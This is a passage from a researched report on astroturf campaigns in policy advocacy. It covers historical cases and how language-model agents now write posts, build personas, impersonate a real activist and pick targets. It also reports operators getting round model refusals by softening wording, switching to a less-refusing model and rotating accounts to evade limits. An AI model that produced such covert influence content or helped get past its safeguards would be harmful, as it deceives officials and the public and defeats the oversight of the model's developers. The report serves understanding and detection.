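# AI-Run Astroturf Campaigns in Policy Advocacy and How They Are Detected

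## What astroturfing is and how it misleads policymakers

Astroturfing is organised, sponsored advocacy that its makers present as the independent opinion of ordinary people. A company, trade association, government or campaign group pays for letters, comments, posts or telephone calls that appear to the official receiving them to come from unconnected citizens who happen to agree. In policy work, the aim is usually to pass, block or soften a law or regulation. For most of its history, people wrote the messages. Language models can now write them, and software agents built on those models can also do some of the planning and sending.

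Scholars have not agreed on a tighter definition. *Inauthentic Authenticity* (Alloing, Fournier and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,120 articles and conference papers that used the word "astroturfing", but only 41 had it in the title and dealt solely with that subject. Some of these papers restrict the term to politics, while others include fake product reviews and click farms. Most share the idea that astroturfing creates the illusion of more grassroots support than exists. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) defines the political kind as a centrally coordinated campaign whose participants pretend to be ordinary citizens acting independently. Under this definition, the accounts may or may not be automated, and the campaign counts as astroturfing even if its content is true.

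### The word

AstroTurf is a brand of artificial grass named after the Houston Astrodome. The earliest political use recorded in Word Histories' *‘Astroturf’* (2021) is from June 1972, when the writer Sam Smith dismissed the newly populist Democratic presidential candidates as salesmen "hawking Astroturf". Senator Lloyd Bentsen of Texas is usually credited with the joke, but his version came later. In August 1985 the *Washington Post* reported that the insurance lobby had spent more than $5 million and generated 1.6 million pieces of mail against proposals to tax fringe benefits and the growing value of life insurance policies. "A fellow from Texas can tell the difference between grass roots and Astro Turf," Bentsen said of the mail that had reached his office.

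Alloing and colleagues connect Bentsen's remark with a tax on alcohol, which conflates two episodes. Popik's *Astroturf (Astroturfing)* dates the alcohol episode to April 1986, when a distillers' association ran newspaper advertisements with coupons for readers to send in. Bentsen's office received 190 coupons, and senders had altered the wording on a third of them to support the tax.

### The line between grassroots lobbying and astroturfing

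A union might email its members a draft letter and ask them to send it to their senator. This is grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact officials, and it is legal. The senator may get ten thousand identical letters, but real members chose to send them and the union doesn't hide its role. Industry associations, labour unions and conservation groups all use form letters, according to the *Commenter's Checklist* from Regulations.gov, the US government's website for comments on proposed rules.

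Some companies pay consultancies to find people who already share their views and help them write to policymakers. An industry of such consultancies has existed in the United States since the 1970s. The sociologist Edward Walker, who wrote *Grassroots for Hire*, told the political scientist Henry Farrell that nearly 40 per cent of the Fortune 500 appear on the firms' client lists, and that federal lobbying law generally does not regulate the work. The supporters are real, so whether this counts as astroturfing depends mostly on what the company discloses. Walker gives three marks of astroturfing: heavy inducements to take part, posing as a mass movement while concealing that there are only one or a few sponsors, and forgery or misrepresentation. He also argues that open campaigns work better because watchdogs and opponents so often expose covert ones. He may be right, but the comparison necessarily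 leaves out covert campaigns that nobody ever exposed.

A firm that invents supporters is astroturfing, even if it discloses its client. It can make up people or file messages under the names of real people who never agreed to them. In the 2017 federal rulemaking on net neutrality, for example, a 19-year-old college student used software to generate fake names for millions of comments, according to the Federalist Society's *Deceased Commenters and Other Problems*.

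### Four questions for grading a campaign

People use "astroturfing", "bots" and "AI-generated" almost interchangeably when they complain about a campaign. Four separate questions help to keep the complaints apart:

1. Did the campaign hide its sponsor?
2. Did it use invented identities, or real ones without their owners' consent?
3. Did a machine write the text?
4. Did AI agents carry out the campaign?

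A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write new text on request, such as forty letters against a rule in forty different voices. A language-model agent is a language model with tools that let it plan and act over many steps, such as looking up an official's address, sending an email, reading the reply and answering it. A campaign is AI-assisted if AI drafts text that people then choose and send. It is AI-orchestrated if agents also decide what to send, when, and as whom. Sellers' descriptions do not always make clear which of the two they offer. *Explaining astroturfing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the marketing firm RedRover describes its service as an army of agents publishing blog posts and Reddit content, which does not specify how much the agents decide for themselves.

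Each of the four can be true when the other three are false. Friends of Glass, one of the cases that Alloing and colleagues discuss, presents itself as a movement of European citizens who like glass bottles, but a public relations agency runs it for the bottle manufacturers. The sponsor is hidden, but the people who signed up are real and mean what they say. As an example of the opposite, Alloing and colleagues cite tweets, supposedly from Amazon employees, that supported the company's campaign against unionisation. The tweets obviously served Amazon's interest, but the people posting them were not the employees they appeared to be.

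Machine-written text is harmless enough on its own, as when a resident asks a chatbot to turn some notes into a letter, reads it, and signs it. An agent can also run a campaign with nothing else wrong, though this is rarer. For example, a tenants' association could announce that an agent will decide which councillor gets which letter on what day, while the members write every letter themselves and agree to its use.

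Some cases are hard to classify. In 2014 Bell Canada encouraged its employees to post favourable reviews of its apps without revealing the company's role, and later paid a penalty. The reviewers were real people but hardly ordinary customers, and Alloing and colleagues place them between authentic and inauthentic. The simplest rule is to treat a real person who conceals an employer or a fee as a hidden-sponsor case, and to keep "false identity" for people who do not exist or did not consent.

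The questions also require different evidence. An investigator can ask a named person whether they sent a letter, but establishing who paid usually takes financial records or a leak. Showing that an agent rather than an employee made the decisions takes logs that only the operator or its software supplier is likely to have. Because this evidence is hard to get, the correct grade will often be "unknown".

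### Where the messages go

Astroturfing got its name from the letters, emails and calls sent to legislators. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, noted in 2023 that elected officials have long used these messages to follow opinion among their constituents, particularly those who pay attention to an issue. Many of the messages now arrive through advocacy software. The Congressional Management Foundation's *Advocacy organizations are focusing on ease and efficiency when lobbying Congress* says that Congress receives an overwhelming volume of emails and calls of little value to policy, and the groups it refers to are mostly legitimate.

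Before making a rule, a US agency must, with some exceptions, publish the proposal and invite "data, views, or arguments" from interested persons under the Administrative Procedure Act. This procedure is called notice-and-comment. The agency collects the comments in a public online file, the docket. It must consider the relevant material in them and explain the basis and purpose of the final rule. If someone challenges the rule in court, the agency must show that it considered and responded to every comment that raised a significant issue.

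That duty applies to issues, and the number of commenters has no formal role in it. The *Commenter's Checklist* tells the public that commenting "is not a vote" and that one well-supported comment may outweigh a thousand form letters. In *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, took no position on how much weight the number of comments should carry. Randolph May, an ACUS senior fellow, added a statement warning against the belief that rulemaking is a plebiscite.

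The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) distinguishes three kinds of comment that news reports tend to merge. Mass comments arrive in large volumes, often as identical copies. *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), a consultants' study for ACUS, uses the term "mass comment campaign" when an organisation orchestrates the copies, though the senders may all be real supporters. Computer-generated comments get their substance from software, which can be much cruder than a language model. Falsely attributed comments carry the name of someone who did not submit them. ACUS considers false attribution especially misleading when the supposed commenter claims first-hand knowledge. An agency can fairly easily set aside a million copies of one sentence, but comments from twenty invented nurses describing conditions on their wards would be harder to dismiss, because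 the agency is supposed to take that kind of comment seriously.

On social media, the audience includes journalists and other users as well as officials. Operators post there under invented identities, called personas or sockpuppets. Platforms police this as "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", which means accounts working together while misleading others about who they are. The term requires both coordination and deception, so it excludes activists who coordinate openly and lone users with false names.

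Astroturf campaigns can also reach legislators through the press, though more slowly. The Christian Science Monitor's *The time-honored practice of Astroturf lobbying* gives the example of a Washington lobbyist who drafts an angry letter and finds a willing local to place it in the hometown paper. The legislator then reads it as news from the district.

Lobbyists also assemble coalitions of named groups, which lets the sponsor benefit from those groups' reputations. Walker describes how Intuit, which sells the tax software TurboTax, recruited local chapters of the civil rights organisation NAACP to show that opposition to a tax-filing reform was broader than expected. Those chapters were real organisations that could speak for themselves, whereas a front group speaks for a sponsor while appearing independent of it. The Consumer Alliance, a Michigan nonprofit that opposed laws to lower drug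 prices for people on low incomes, falls between the two. Lyon and Maxwell (2004) report in *Astroturf* that a public relations firm with funding from the drug industry used the Alliance's letterhead to collect signatures.

### Why officials read meaning into numbers and variety

Officials need information that only other people have, such as how many constituents care about a bill and how much, and those people often have a reason to exaggerate. *Exploiting Information Power*, a Princeton teaching chapter on lobbying, gives the example of civil engineers who recommend spending on bridges. Engineers gain from the spending whatever state the bridges are in, so an official learns nothing from the recommendation alone. The official has reason to believe it only if the engineers would not have recommended spending on sound bridges.

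Lobbying costs can supply that condition. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, an official must decide how strictly to regulate a new factory whose harm to the town is either low or high. The official wants strictness *p* to match harm *θ*, and loses (*p* − *θ*)² from any mismatch. Without more information, the official sets strictness halfway between the two levels of harm, which differ by *D*. A local group knows the true level, but its preferred policy differs from the official's by a fixed bias *δ*. If lobbying is free and *δ* exceeds *D*/2, the group makes the same claim whatever the facts, so a sensible official ignores it. If lobbying costs between *D*(2*δ* − *D*) and *D*(2*δ* + *D*), the group pays to make the claim only when it is true, so the official can believe it.

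Suppose *D* = 1 and *δ* = 1, and the group leans towards lenient rules. Convincing the official that harm is low is then worth 3 to the group if harm really is low, and 1 if it is high. If lobbying costs 2, the group gains only when its claim is true. But if the factory's owner secretly covers 1.5 of that cost, the group pays 0.5 and gains by lobbying in both cases, so an official who does not know about the subsidy regulates a harmful factory too leniently. An official who suspects a subsidy can't rely on the message even when it is true. Lyon and Maxwell conclude that requiring disclosure of such spending would help the official, though only partly, since firms can also weaken a critical group's opposition by paying it openly.

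The same reasoning explains why large volumes of letters once impressed legislators. Writing and mailing a letter took effort, so a constituent who did it presumably cared about the issue. Cluverius (2017), in *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, argues that email made volume a poor sign of how much constituents care, because producing ten thousand messages now takes about as much effort as producing a hundred. In Cluverius's survey of state legislators, the volume of messages had no effect on their responses to prominent issues and a negative effect on their responses to less prominent ones. Legislators may vote differently from how they answer a survey, and they may not like to admit that a flood of mail influences them. Still, the result counts against the idea that whoever sends the most emails wins.

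Letters that differ in wording, length and handwriting are harder to discount than ten thousand copies of one letter, because the copies point to one organiser while the varied letters look like the work of many people who each took some trouble. Campaign firms understood this well before AI. The head of one, Davies Communications, said its telephone staff would ask people to write a letter and, if they had no time, pass them to a writer who was standing by. The firm used different stamps and envelopes, and for an elderly woman it might write the letter by hand on "little kitty cat stationery". The people were real and had agreed on the telephone, but the firm manufactured the evidence of effort, and it had to pay staff for every letter.

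Language models remove most of that labour. The Brennan Center noted that regulators uncovered the fake net neutrality comments of 2017 only because hundreds of thousands of them were so alike, and warned that generative AI could produce millions of distinct ones. How much this helps a campaign depends on what officials rely on instead of volume, which Cluverius says is trust. If that is right, fluent letters from strangers may achieve little in any quantity, and a campaign would gain more by faking a sender the official already has reason to believe.

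## Front groups and fabricated letters before language models

Campaigns borrowed trusted names and bought or invented ordinary supporters long before software could write a passable letter. The four American cases below cover most of the range of these tactics. They are ordered from least to most fake, from a group whose members were real smokers to a federal docket in which about four in five comments were bogus. None involved a language model or AI agent, so of the four grading questions, their answers differ only on those about the sponsor and the identities.

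### The National Smokers Alliance

In 1993, as health campaigners pressed for tighter rules on smoking, the US tobacco industry set up an organisation of smokers called the National Smokers Alliance. It operated nationally from 1994 to 1999 and opposed stricter regulation and higher tobacco taxes, according to *Consent and counter-mobilization* (2007), a history of the group. The cigarette maker Philip Morris gave the Alliance money, and the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller ran it. One of the firm's vice presidents was also the Alliance's president.

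Stauber (1994), an open opponent of the campaign, described its recruiting in detail in *Burson-Marsteller and the National Smokers Alliance*. The Alliance paid hundreds of young people, most of them unemployed students, to sign up smokers in bars and bowling alleys. Its membership director said that 180 recruiters in Chicago enrolled more than 40,000 people in two months, or about 220 each, and that national membership had passed 300,000. People who called the toll-free number in the Alliance's full-page newspaper advertisements received a newsletter, cards for recruiting friends, and stickers to leave in shops and restaurants showing how much a smoker had spent there. When the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) was considering new rules on smoking at work, the Alliance wrote to hundreds of thousands of smokers and urged them to send the agency letters opposing the rules.

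The membership figure comes from the Alliance itself, and signing a card in a bar is weak evidence of conviction. Still, even Stauber did not accuse the Alliance of inventing anyone. It did conceal its sponsors, leaving the names of its corporate funders and organisers off its materials. The industry had an obvious reason to hide its role. In 1990 Brennan Dawson of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, had asked whether people wouldn't see smokers' groups as an arm of the industry if the industry funded them and brought them to Washington.

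The Alliance did not hide its backers well. By May 1994 a journalist at the *National Journal* was writing that it looked more and more like a subsidiary of Burson-Marsteller. Officials who followed the political press could have discounted the letters, but smokers who joined in bowling alleys probably did not know who was paying the recruiters.

In a smaller California project, Philip Morris misled supporters about the purpose as well as the funding. The company reportedly gave half a million dollars to a public relations firm, which set up a group named Californians for Statewide Smoking Restrictions. The group collected signatures for a referendum that would have abolished hundreds of stricter local ordinances. According to Stauber, the name was meant to fool the people signing.

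As for results, *Consent and counter-mobilization* concludes that the Alliance's efforts to weaken regulation and taxes worked "only for some campaigns".

### The trade in public participation

Recruiting of this kind is an established business. Walker, who wrote *Grassroots for Hire*, told CNN in 2018 that hundreds of such firms operate across the United States. The Lens' *Actors were paid to support Entergy's power plant* repeated his remark in covering a scandal in New Orleans. The firms have many Fortune 500 clients, but they often recruit real people who already agree with the client, so we can't infer from the client list how many of those companies deceived anyone.

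A client who buys this service usually can't see how the firm found the supporters. The firm promises real people with real opinions, and checking would mean asking awkward questions of a contractor who is delivering what the client wants. Those questions were central to the New Orleans case.

### Paid supporters in New Orleans

In July 2017 Entergy New Orleans, the city's electricity company, applied for the second time to build a gas-fired power plant costing about $210 million. The city council regulates the company, and its utility committee scheduled a public hearing for 16 October. Entergy sought help from the Hawthorn Group, a public relations firm in Virginia, which first proposed a standing organisation of supporters, led by respected local figures, for up to $663,000 over six months. Entergy chose a much smaller job. Entergy's *Report of Investigation* (2018) describes a contract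 for Hawthorn to bring 75 supporters to the hearing, ten of whom would speak.

Entergy went ahead with this plan despite a warning from Hawthorn's president, Suzanne Hammelman. The Lens' *Documents detail price, logistics behind the campaign to pay actors* (2018) quotes her telling the company that, with no organisation behind the crowd, people would ask "who are these people and WHY did they turn out?"

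Hawthorn then hired Crowds on Demand, a Los Angeles company that supplies people for protests and public meetings, and told it not to disclose the client. Its recruiters advertised on Facebook, and word spread through the local film industry. The recruiters offered $60 to sit through the hearing in an orange T-shirt and $200 for a "speaking role", and asked recruits to sign non-disclosure agreements. Would-be speakers auditioned by video. An organiser then sent them more than 30 talking points, asked them to pick their favourites, and turned their choices into a speech. One recruit, Keith Keough, thought the job was a commercial. Another, also an actor, recognised ten to fifteen people from local film work.

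Hawthorn's initial price was $28,680, and extra shirts raised it to $32,142. At the advertised rates, 65 silent supporters and ten speakers would have earned $5,900 in total, about a fifth of the initial price. Most of the money presumably went on shirts, organisers and the two firms' fees.

Entergy employees, retirees and union members also attended, unpaid, and many wore the same orange shirts as the recruits. Hammelman had encouraged this because it would reduce questions about who the recruits were. It also makes the turnout hard to interpret. Of the 99 people who filled in speaker cards, 47 supported the plant, 32 opposed it and 20 gave no position, but the cards don't show how many of the 47 were paid to attend. People in orange shirts helped fill the chamber, and security staff kept out residents who arrived late.

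Entergy hired Hawthorn again for a committee meeting in February 2018, this time to provide 30 supporters, ten of whom would speak. The evening before the meeting, an Entergy executive urged colleagues to get their people in ahead of the bus from New Orleans East, where the plant was to be built.

Entergy's own lawyers investigated and concluded that nobody at the company knew about the payments. The Lens' *Documents show Entergy, PR firm knew more about astroturfing campaign* makes that hard to accept entirely. Entergy's communications manager received three separate allegations of paid supporters, the first within days of the October hearing. In the thousands of pages that Entergy gave the council, the manager never asked Hawthorn whether the allegations were true, but did ask for talking points in case someone raised them. Before the first hearing, Entergy's chief executive, Charles Rice,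 had written, "If Hawthorn can get more people I will pay", according to The Lens' *Entergy investigators*, which cites the findings of an inquiry the council commissioned. The inquiry concluded that Entergy's executives "knew or should have known". Entergy accepted only that it should have known. Several people at the company had reason to ask about the cash and did not, but none of the evidence proves that an executive was told about it.

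The council approved the plant by six votes to one on 8 March 2018, before The Lens published its story. No one had hired a crowd for that meeting, and opponents dominated the room, which is some evidence that the actors did not decide the vote. One organiser had also told a recruit beforehand that the council already supported the plant. But Susan Guidry, the only member to vote against it, thought the orange shirts had a large effect on public opinion.

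In February 2019 the New Orleans City Council fined Entergy $5 million, or about 2.4 per cent of the plant's cost. The council had called the fine the largest single penalty in its history. The Lens' *Entergy fined $5 million, can move forward with new power plant* (2019) reported that the same vote automatically withdrew resolutions that would have rescinded the plant's approval. In June 2019 a trial judge sided with opponents and voided the approval because residents had been unable to get into a public meeting, but the Louisiana Court of Appeal (2020) reversed part of that judgment. The plant opened on 31 May 2020, according to *Open Meetings Law Violation*, a page by the Alliance for Affordable Energy, one of the groups that fought it. Hawthorn refunded its fee, and the council began to require speakers to disclose any payment, including meals and transport.

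The campaign clearly hid its sponsor, which settles the first grading question. The answer to the second is less clear. The speakers were real people who had agreed to appear, so under the rule for people who conceal a fee, the case counts as a hidden sponsor and not as false identity. But some of them had no opinion on the plant at all, so they were much further from being real supporters than the smokers of the 1990s were.

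### Forged letters to Congress

Hawthorn had already been through a similar scandal. In June 2009 the US House of Representatives was about to vote on the Waxman-Markey bill, which would limit greenhouse gas emissions. The American Coalition for Clean Coal Electricity, a trade association of coal and power companies, wanted the bill changed to hold down electricity prices. *Fraudulent Letters Opposing Clean Energy Legislation* (2010), the transcript of a hearing by the House Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming, describes what happened next.

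The coalition had paid Hawthorn more than $7 million in 2008. About two weeks before the vote, Hawthorn hired another firm, Bonner & Associates, for $43,500, to obtain letters from organisations of veterans, older people and minorities. Hawthorn gave Bonner a list of seven Democratic members whom it thought it could persuade to vote no, according to Mother Jones' *Inside Bonner’s Climate Letter Forgeries* (2009), which also reported that the contract was verbal. (The coalition told the committee that it had wanted amendments, and had never opposed the bill itself.)

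Bonner hired temporary staff. On 12 June, the first day of the job, one of them produced five letters from the Charlottesville branch of the NAACP, on its letterhead and signed with the names of invented officers. The NAACP in fact supported much of the bill. More letters followed. One was written in the name of Creciendo Juntos, a local Hispanic network, and signed by an "Asst Member Coordinator". The Charlottesville *Daily Progress* found that neither the person nor the post existed, in a story that the Society of Environmental Journalists excerpted. Another was written in the name of a closed branch of the American Association of University Women. It combined one member's home address with the name of another, who had died before the bill was debated.

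Tom Perriello, a first-term Democrat whose district included Charlottesville, told the committee that he regularly called many of the groups named as senders of the forged letters to hear their views. A letter from a group that a legislator trusts carries weight, but the legislator may also call the group. Perriello thought the forgers were naive not to expect this.

Bonner sent 58 letters. The firm identified 12 as fabricated, and the coalition's lawyers doubted two more. The other 44 passed the lawyers' examination, so most of the letters were apparently authentic even in the best-known forgery scandal of the period. The contract price works out at $750 a letter. The firm had a two-week deadline, and forging a letter takes far less time than persuading an organisation to send one.

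Jack Bonner, the firm's founder, blamed one rogue temporary employee who had ignored instructions. Edward Markey, who chaired the committee and co-sponsored the bill, blamed a lack of oversight, since none of Bonner, Hawthorn and the coalition had checked the letters before they went out. Markey was not neutral, but the firm's own remedy supports his view. After the scandal, Bonner promised to call every group that signed a letter before delivering it. That simple check would have caught the forgeries.

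Bonner's staff discovered the fraud on 22 or 23 June. They fired the employee and told Hawthorn, but no one told the members of Congress before the House narrowly passed the bill on 26 June. The firm first called two of the three affected offices on 1 July and did not reach their staff until 13 July. Perriello voted for the bill despite the letters. Facing South's *“Clean coal” group behind forged anti-climate bill letters tied to deceptive tactics* (2009) noted that the other two recipients, Kathy Dahlkemper and Chris Carney, voted against it, but nobody has shown that the letters influenced either of them.

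The penalties were mostly private. Bonner referred the employee to federal prosecutors and received no fee. The coalition reprimanded three executives, docked them substantial sums and permanently stopped working with Bonner. Hawthorn was still doing this kind of work eight years later, when Entergy hired it.

### Net neutrality, 2017

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, considered repealing its net neutrality rules. The rules stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies more to reach customers faster. The FCC received a record 22 million-plus comments. In May 2021 Letitia James, the New York Attorney General, published the findings of an investigation into them. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reported for the Associated Press that the investigation found nearly 18 million of the comments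 were fake and came from three sources.

| Who filed them | Fake comments | Position | Names used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms working for the broadband industry | More than 8.5 million | For repeal | Real people, without consent |
| A 19-year-old in California | More than 7.7 million | Against repeal | Invented |
| Unidentified | More than 1.6 million | Against repeal | Origin unknown; many addresses outside the US |

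The three add up to 17.8 million, about 81 per cent of the total. That leaves a little over four million comments that the investigators did not class as fake.

The industry ran its $4.2 million campaign through Broadband for America, a nonprofit whose members include AT&T, Comcast, Charter and CenturyLink. In internal documents that the Attorney General's office obtained, the organisers described their aim as making repeal appear to have "widespread grassroots support", which would give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover". They also hid the industry's involvement.

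Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reported that Broadband for America hired six lead generators, companies that collect possible customers' contact details and sell them to marketers. These firms were supposed to attract people to their websites with gift cards and sweepstakes, then ask them to join the campaign. A person who agreed would have been a real, if lightly committed, supporter. But nearly every firm "simply fabricated consumers' responses", according to the Attorney General's report, quoted by Common Dreams (2021). They took names and addresses they had collected earlier for other purposes and claimed that those people had consented. One firm copied details that thieves had stolen in a data breach and posted online.

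The victims included two US senators, Democrat Jeff Merkley and Republican Pat Toomey, who complained to Pai in 2018 that someone had used their identities "to express viewpoints we do not hold", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021). The firms also sent about half a million fake letters to Congress.

The Attorney General's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud", so it did not find that they had broken New York law, although it criticised the organisers for ignoring warning signs. Three of the lead generators agreed to pay penalties. Much as in the coal and Entergy cases, the sponsor paid for real supporters, a contractor further down the chain supplied false ones, and everyone above could say that nobody had told them. Perriello had told the House committee in 2009 that six or seven layers often separate the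 people who commission a campaign from the person who forges the letter.

The $4.2 million budget works out to about 49 cents for each of the 8.5 million comments, or about 47 cents a message if it also paid for the letters to Congress. Hawthorn agreed to pay roughly 1,500 times as much for each of Bonner's letters. The products were very different, because Bonner was selling the endorsement of an organisation that a particular legislator knew, while the lead generators were selling bulk messages in the names of strangers.

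Producing the text must have accounted for very little of the 49 cents. The college student in California, on the other side of the debate, filed nearly as many comments using software that made up names. So in 2017, one teenager with almost no budget could already file millions of comments. The industry's money was meant to pay for obtaining the consent of real people at real addresses, but the firms it hired took the money without obtaining it.

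The student had no known sponsor, so the 7.7 million comments were, strictly speaking, fabrication rather than astroturfing, which requires sponsored advocacy. They must have looked much the same to an FCC official reading the docket. With the unidentified batch, they brought the fake comments against repeal to 9.3 million, about 800,000 more than the industry's. The FCC still repealed the rules, whatever the comments did for the chairman's "cover".

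### How the campaigns came to light

Repeated wording exposed five of the Bonner forgeries. After Creciendo Juntos told Perriello's office about its fake letter, his staff remembered reading similar phrases elsewhere. They went back through their mail and found the five NAACP letters. In 2017, the data scientist Jeff Kao used software to compare the text of comments on the FCC docket and found repeated wording on a much larger scale.

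Repetition shows only that letters have a common origin, which is also true of honest form letters. To show that a letter was false, someone had to ask the supposed author. Creciendo Juntos, the University Women and the two senators could all deny writing what bore their names. The student's commenters were invented, so an investigator who wrote to them would get no answer. That silence would not prove they were fake, because many real people don't answer such letters either.

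In New Orleans, where there was no forged name for anyone to deny, a recruit's friend exposed the scheme. Danil Faust, a local political candidate, arrived late at the October hearing and saw his close friend Keough sitting in an orange shirt. Keough put a finger to his lips. Faust got the story out of him afterwards and posted it on Twitter within a week, but The Lens took until the following May to find other recruits who would talk and to collect the recruiters' messages. Hawthorn's contact at Crowds on Demand had dismissed Faust's posts as a bluff from a source with little credibility.

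None of this identified who had paid, and investigators needed records to find out. Entergy's invoices and emails came out because the council opened an inquiry. The council then gave its investigators the power to subpoena documents and question witnesses under oath. The House committee obtained Bonner's files, including the email listing the seven targets. In the FCC case, BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* notes that the outlet's reporters had traced many of the fake comments in 2019, two years before the Attorney General's office published the industry's spending and its internal statements of purpose.

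In each of these three cases, the evidence came out after the decision. The public learned about the Charlottesville letters a month after the House vote, and about the New Orleans actors two months after the council voted. The full account of the FCC comments came more than three years after the repeal, and the Attorney General's office never identified who filed the remaining 1.6 million.

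## How language-model agents run a campaign and what they save

Older astroturf campaigns needed a lot of labour, from recruiting smokers in bars to writing speeches for paid supporters. Language-model agents can now do some of this work. The best public evidence of how they do it comes from two networks of fake accounts that joined political arguments on social media.

Linvill and Warren, researchers at Clemson University, found the larger network on X in 2024. In *Digital Yard Signs* (2024), they counted at least 686 accounts and more than 130,000 posts, the earliest from that January. The accounts posed as American conservatives, and a language model wrote their posts. They backed Donald Trump for president and took sides in several congressional races. They also opposed a World Health Organization treaty on pandemics and defended North Carolina's voter identification law. Linvill and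 Warren did not identify who ran the network. They thought it too elaborate for a lone enthusiast, and its targets did not look like a foreign government's, so they suggested it might be a domestic campaign.

The other network, described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), was a business that sold political influence to clients in several countries. Its operator used the company's Claude models to run more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook. Claude wrote for the accounts and decided whether each one should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. Candid.Technology, which covered Anthropic's full report, wrote that at least four campaigns had used the network. The network's politics resembled those of state-backed campaigns, but Anthropic could not confirm that any state was a client.

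Both networks hid their sponsors, invented their identities and posted machine-written text. Agents carried out the 2025 network's campaign in a qualified sense, since people chose the clients and the message while Claude made the decisions from post to post. Whether agents carried out the Clemson network's campaign is unknown. A model evidently wrote replies with little supervision, but the posts don't show whether software or a person picked the conversations.

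Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds nine cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, and it can see only the people who use its models. The cases are therefore good evidence of what operators have tried, but they don't reliably show how common any of it is.

### Choosing targets

Hawthorn needed political knowledge, and probably not much time, to list seven persuadable House members in 2009. A platform aimed at Malaysia in 2026 did the same job on a far larger scale. An operator that Anthropic linked to a technology company in Istanbul used Claude to build it. The platform combined census data, election data and millions of voter records, and it profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies around disputes over race, religion and royalty.

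Another operator, whom Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, had Claude help compile personal files on 18 members of the European Parliament and prominent journalists. A lobbying firm would normally give that research to junior staff.

In each case, a person had already decided the campaign's purpose. The Malaysian platform's seller also had to find customers, and pursued a contract with the country's communications regulator, apparently without success. In the Clemson network, the targets followed the political calendar. For instance, the accounts attacked three Democratic senators over the pandemic treaty in May 2024 and supported candidates in two Republican primaries, both of whom lost. Somebody with an interest in those contests presumably chose the targets.

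### Building personas

The student who flooded the net neutrality docket in 2017 needed software only to make up names. A persona that argues with people for months needs a history and a consistent voice, which used to require an employee to keep notes. In the 2025 network, the operator gave each account a political alignment and kept a running record of its attributes, past exchanges and the themes it had pushed. According to Candid.Technology, the accounts were also instructed to respond with humour or sarcasm whenever someone accused them of being bots.

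Models can also supply the rest of a false identity. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites under the names of invented journalists. More than 250 commenting accounts, many with AI-generated faces, amplified the sites. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network, probably based in China, that used ChatGPT to pose as Americans from various backgrounds and criticise the construction of US data centres.

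An operation that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin (MEK), an exiled Iranian opposition group, impersonated a real activist. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to copy his style, then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an impersonator. If Cluverius is right that legislators respond to trust more than to volume, such impersonation matters more to policymakers than a thousand invented people would.

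People still seem to do some of the work on personas. Linvill and Warren noticed that many of the Clemson accounts had banner images that someone seemed to have matched carefully to the profile pictures. A model can't give a new account an audience. The Clemson accounts averaged about 24 followers, most of which also seemed to be fake.

### Writing the messages

The savings are clearest at the writing stage. In a simple case of AI-assisted astroturfing in 2026, a single operator in Kenya asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets that would read like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many of them praised the energy minister for stopping a planned rise in electricity tariffs. The operator supplied the topic, talking points and hashtags, and used the same template to promote retail brands. Anthropic found no sign that the tweets reached anyone beyond the fake accounts and local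 influencers who posted them.

The French agency's sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and its system sometimes rewrote one news story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Human writers could do this too, but a firm would have to pay them for both versions.

The operator linked to the Emirates wrote for a much smaller audience, using Claude to ghost-write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Neither speech was to mention the Emirates. The arrangement closely resembles the paid speeches in New Orleans. Anthropic's account of what happened next is inconsistent. In its summary of trends, Anthropic refers to testimony delivered in a live session, but in its description of the case it says it could not confirm that the testimony reached its intended audience.

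A campaign still needs people to read the output if it wants to avoid posting obvious mistakes. Some of the Clemson accounts posted replies that identified themselves as AI-written or included parts of the operator's instructions. An editor would have easily caught these, so probably nobody was checking. The MEK-linked operation, by contrast, passed its material through correctors, managers and an approval committee.

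Models also refuse some requests, which gives the operator more work. When Claude identified one of the Malaysian platform's dossiers as political defamation, the operator negotiated milder wording and carried on. The Clemson network switched in June 2024 from an OpenAI model to Dolphin, which its developer had tuned to refuse less.

### Posting and replying

Before language models, influence operations employed people to reply to strangers all day. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) cites a report that one Russian operation expected each employee to write 200 comments a shift. At that rate, the Clemson network's 130,000 posts would have taken 650 shifts.

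The Clemson accounts only replied to other people's posts. An account with no real followers can get some views this way, because people are already reading the thread. A typical reply got several dozen views. If the average was 30, the whole network got about four million views, but they were spread so thinly that few people can have seen many of the posts. By mid-September the network had received 3,131 likes and 2,453 reposts, or about one like or repost for every 23 posts. The accounts also replied to posts about sport, probably to look like ordinary users. They did not respond to anyone who answered them.

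The 2025 network was more selective, since Claude could decide that an account should ignore a post. Anthropic says the network "engaged with" tens of thousands of authentic accounts. This figure seems to count the people the network approached, so we can't tell from it how many responded or even noticed. None of the network's content went viral. The operator apparently wanted long-lasting accounts that pushed fairly moderate views.

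An operation in Bangladesh came closest to running without supervision. One person used a program that prompted Claude to fabricate political news in fixed batches. The output moved through shared folders to be turned into audio and video, and a second program scheduled the videos for publication. Anthropic describes the process as semi-autonomous. The operator still had to rotate through 29 Claude accounts to get around limits and avoid detection. Much of the remaining human work in these cases is keeping accounts active on platforms whose owners want to remove them.

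### Adjusting to results

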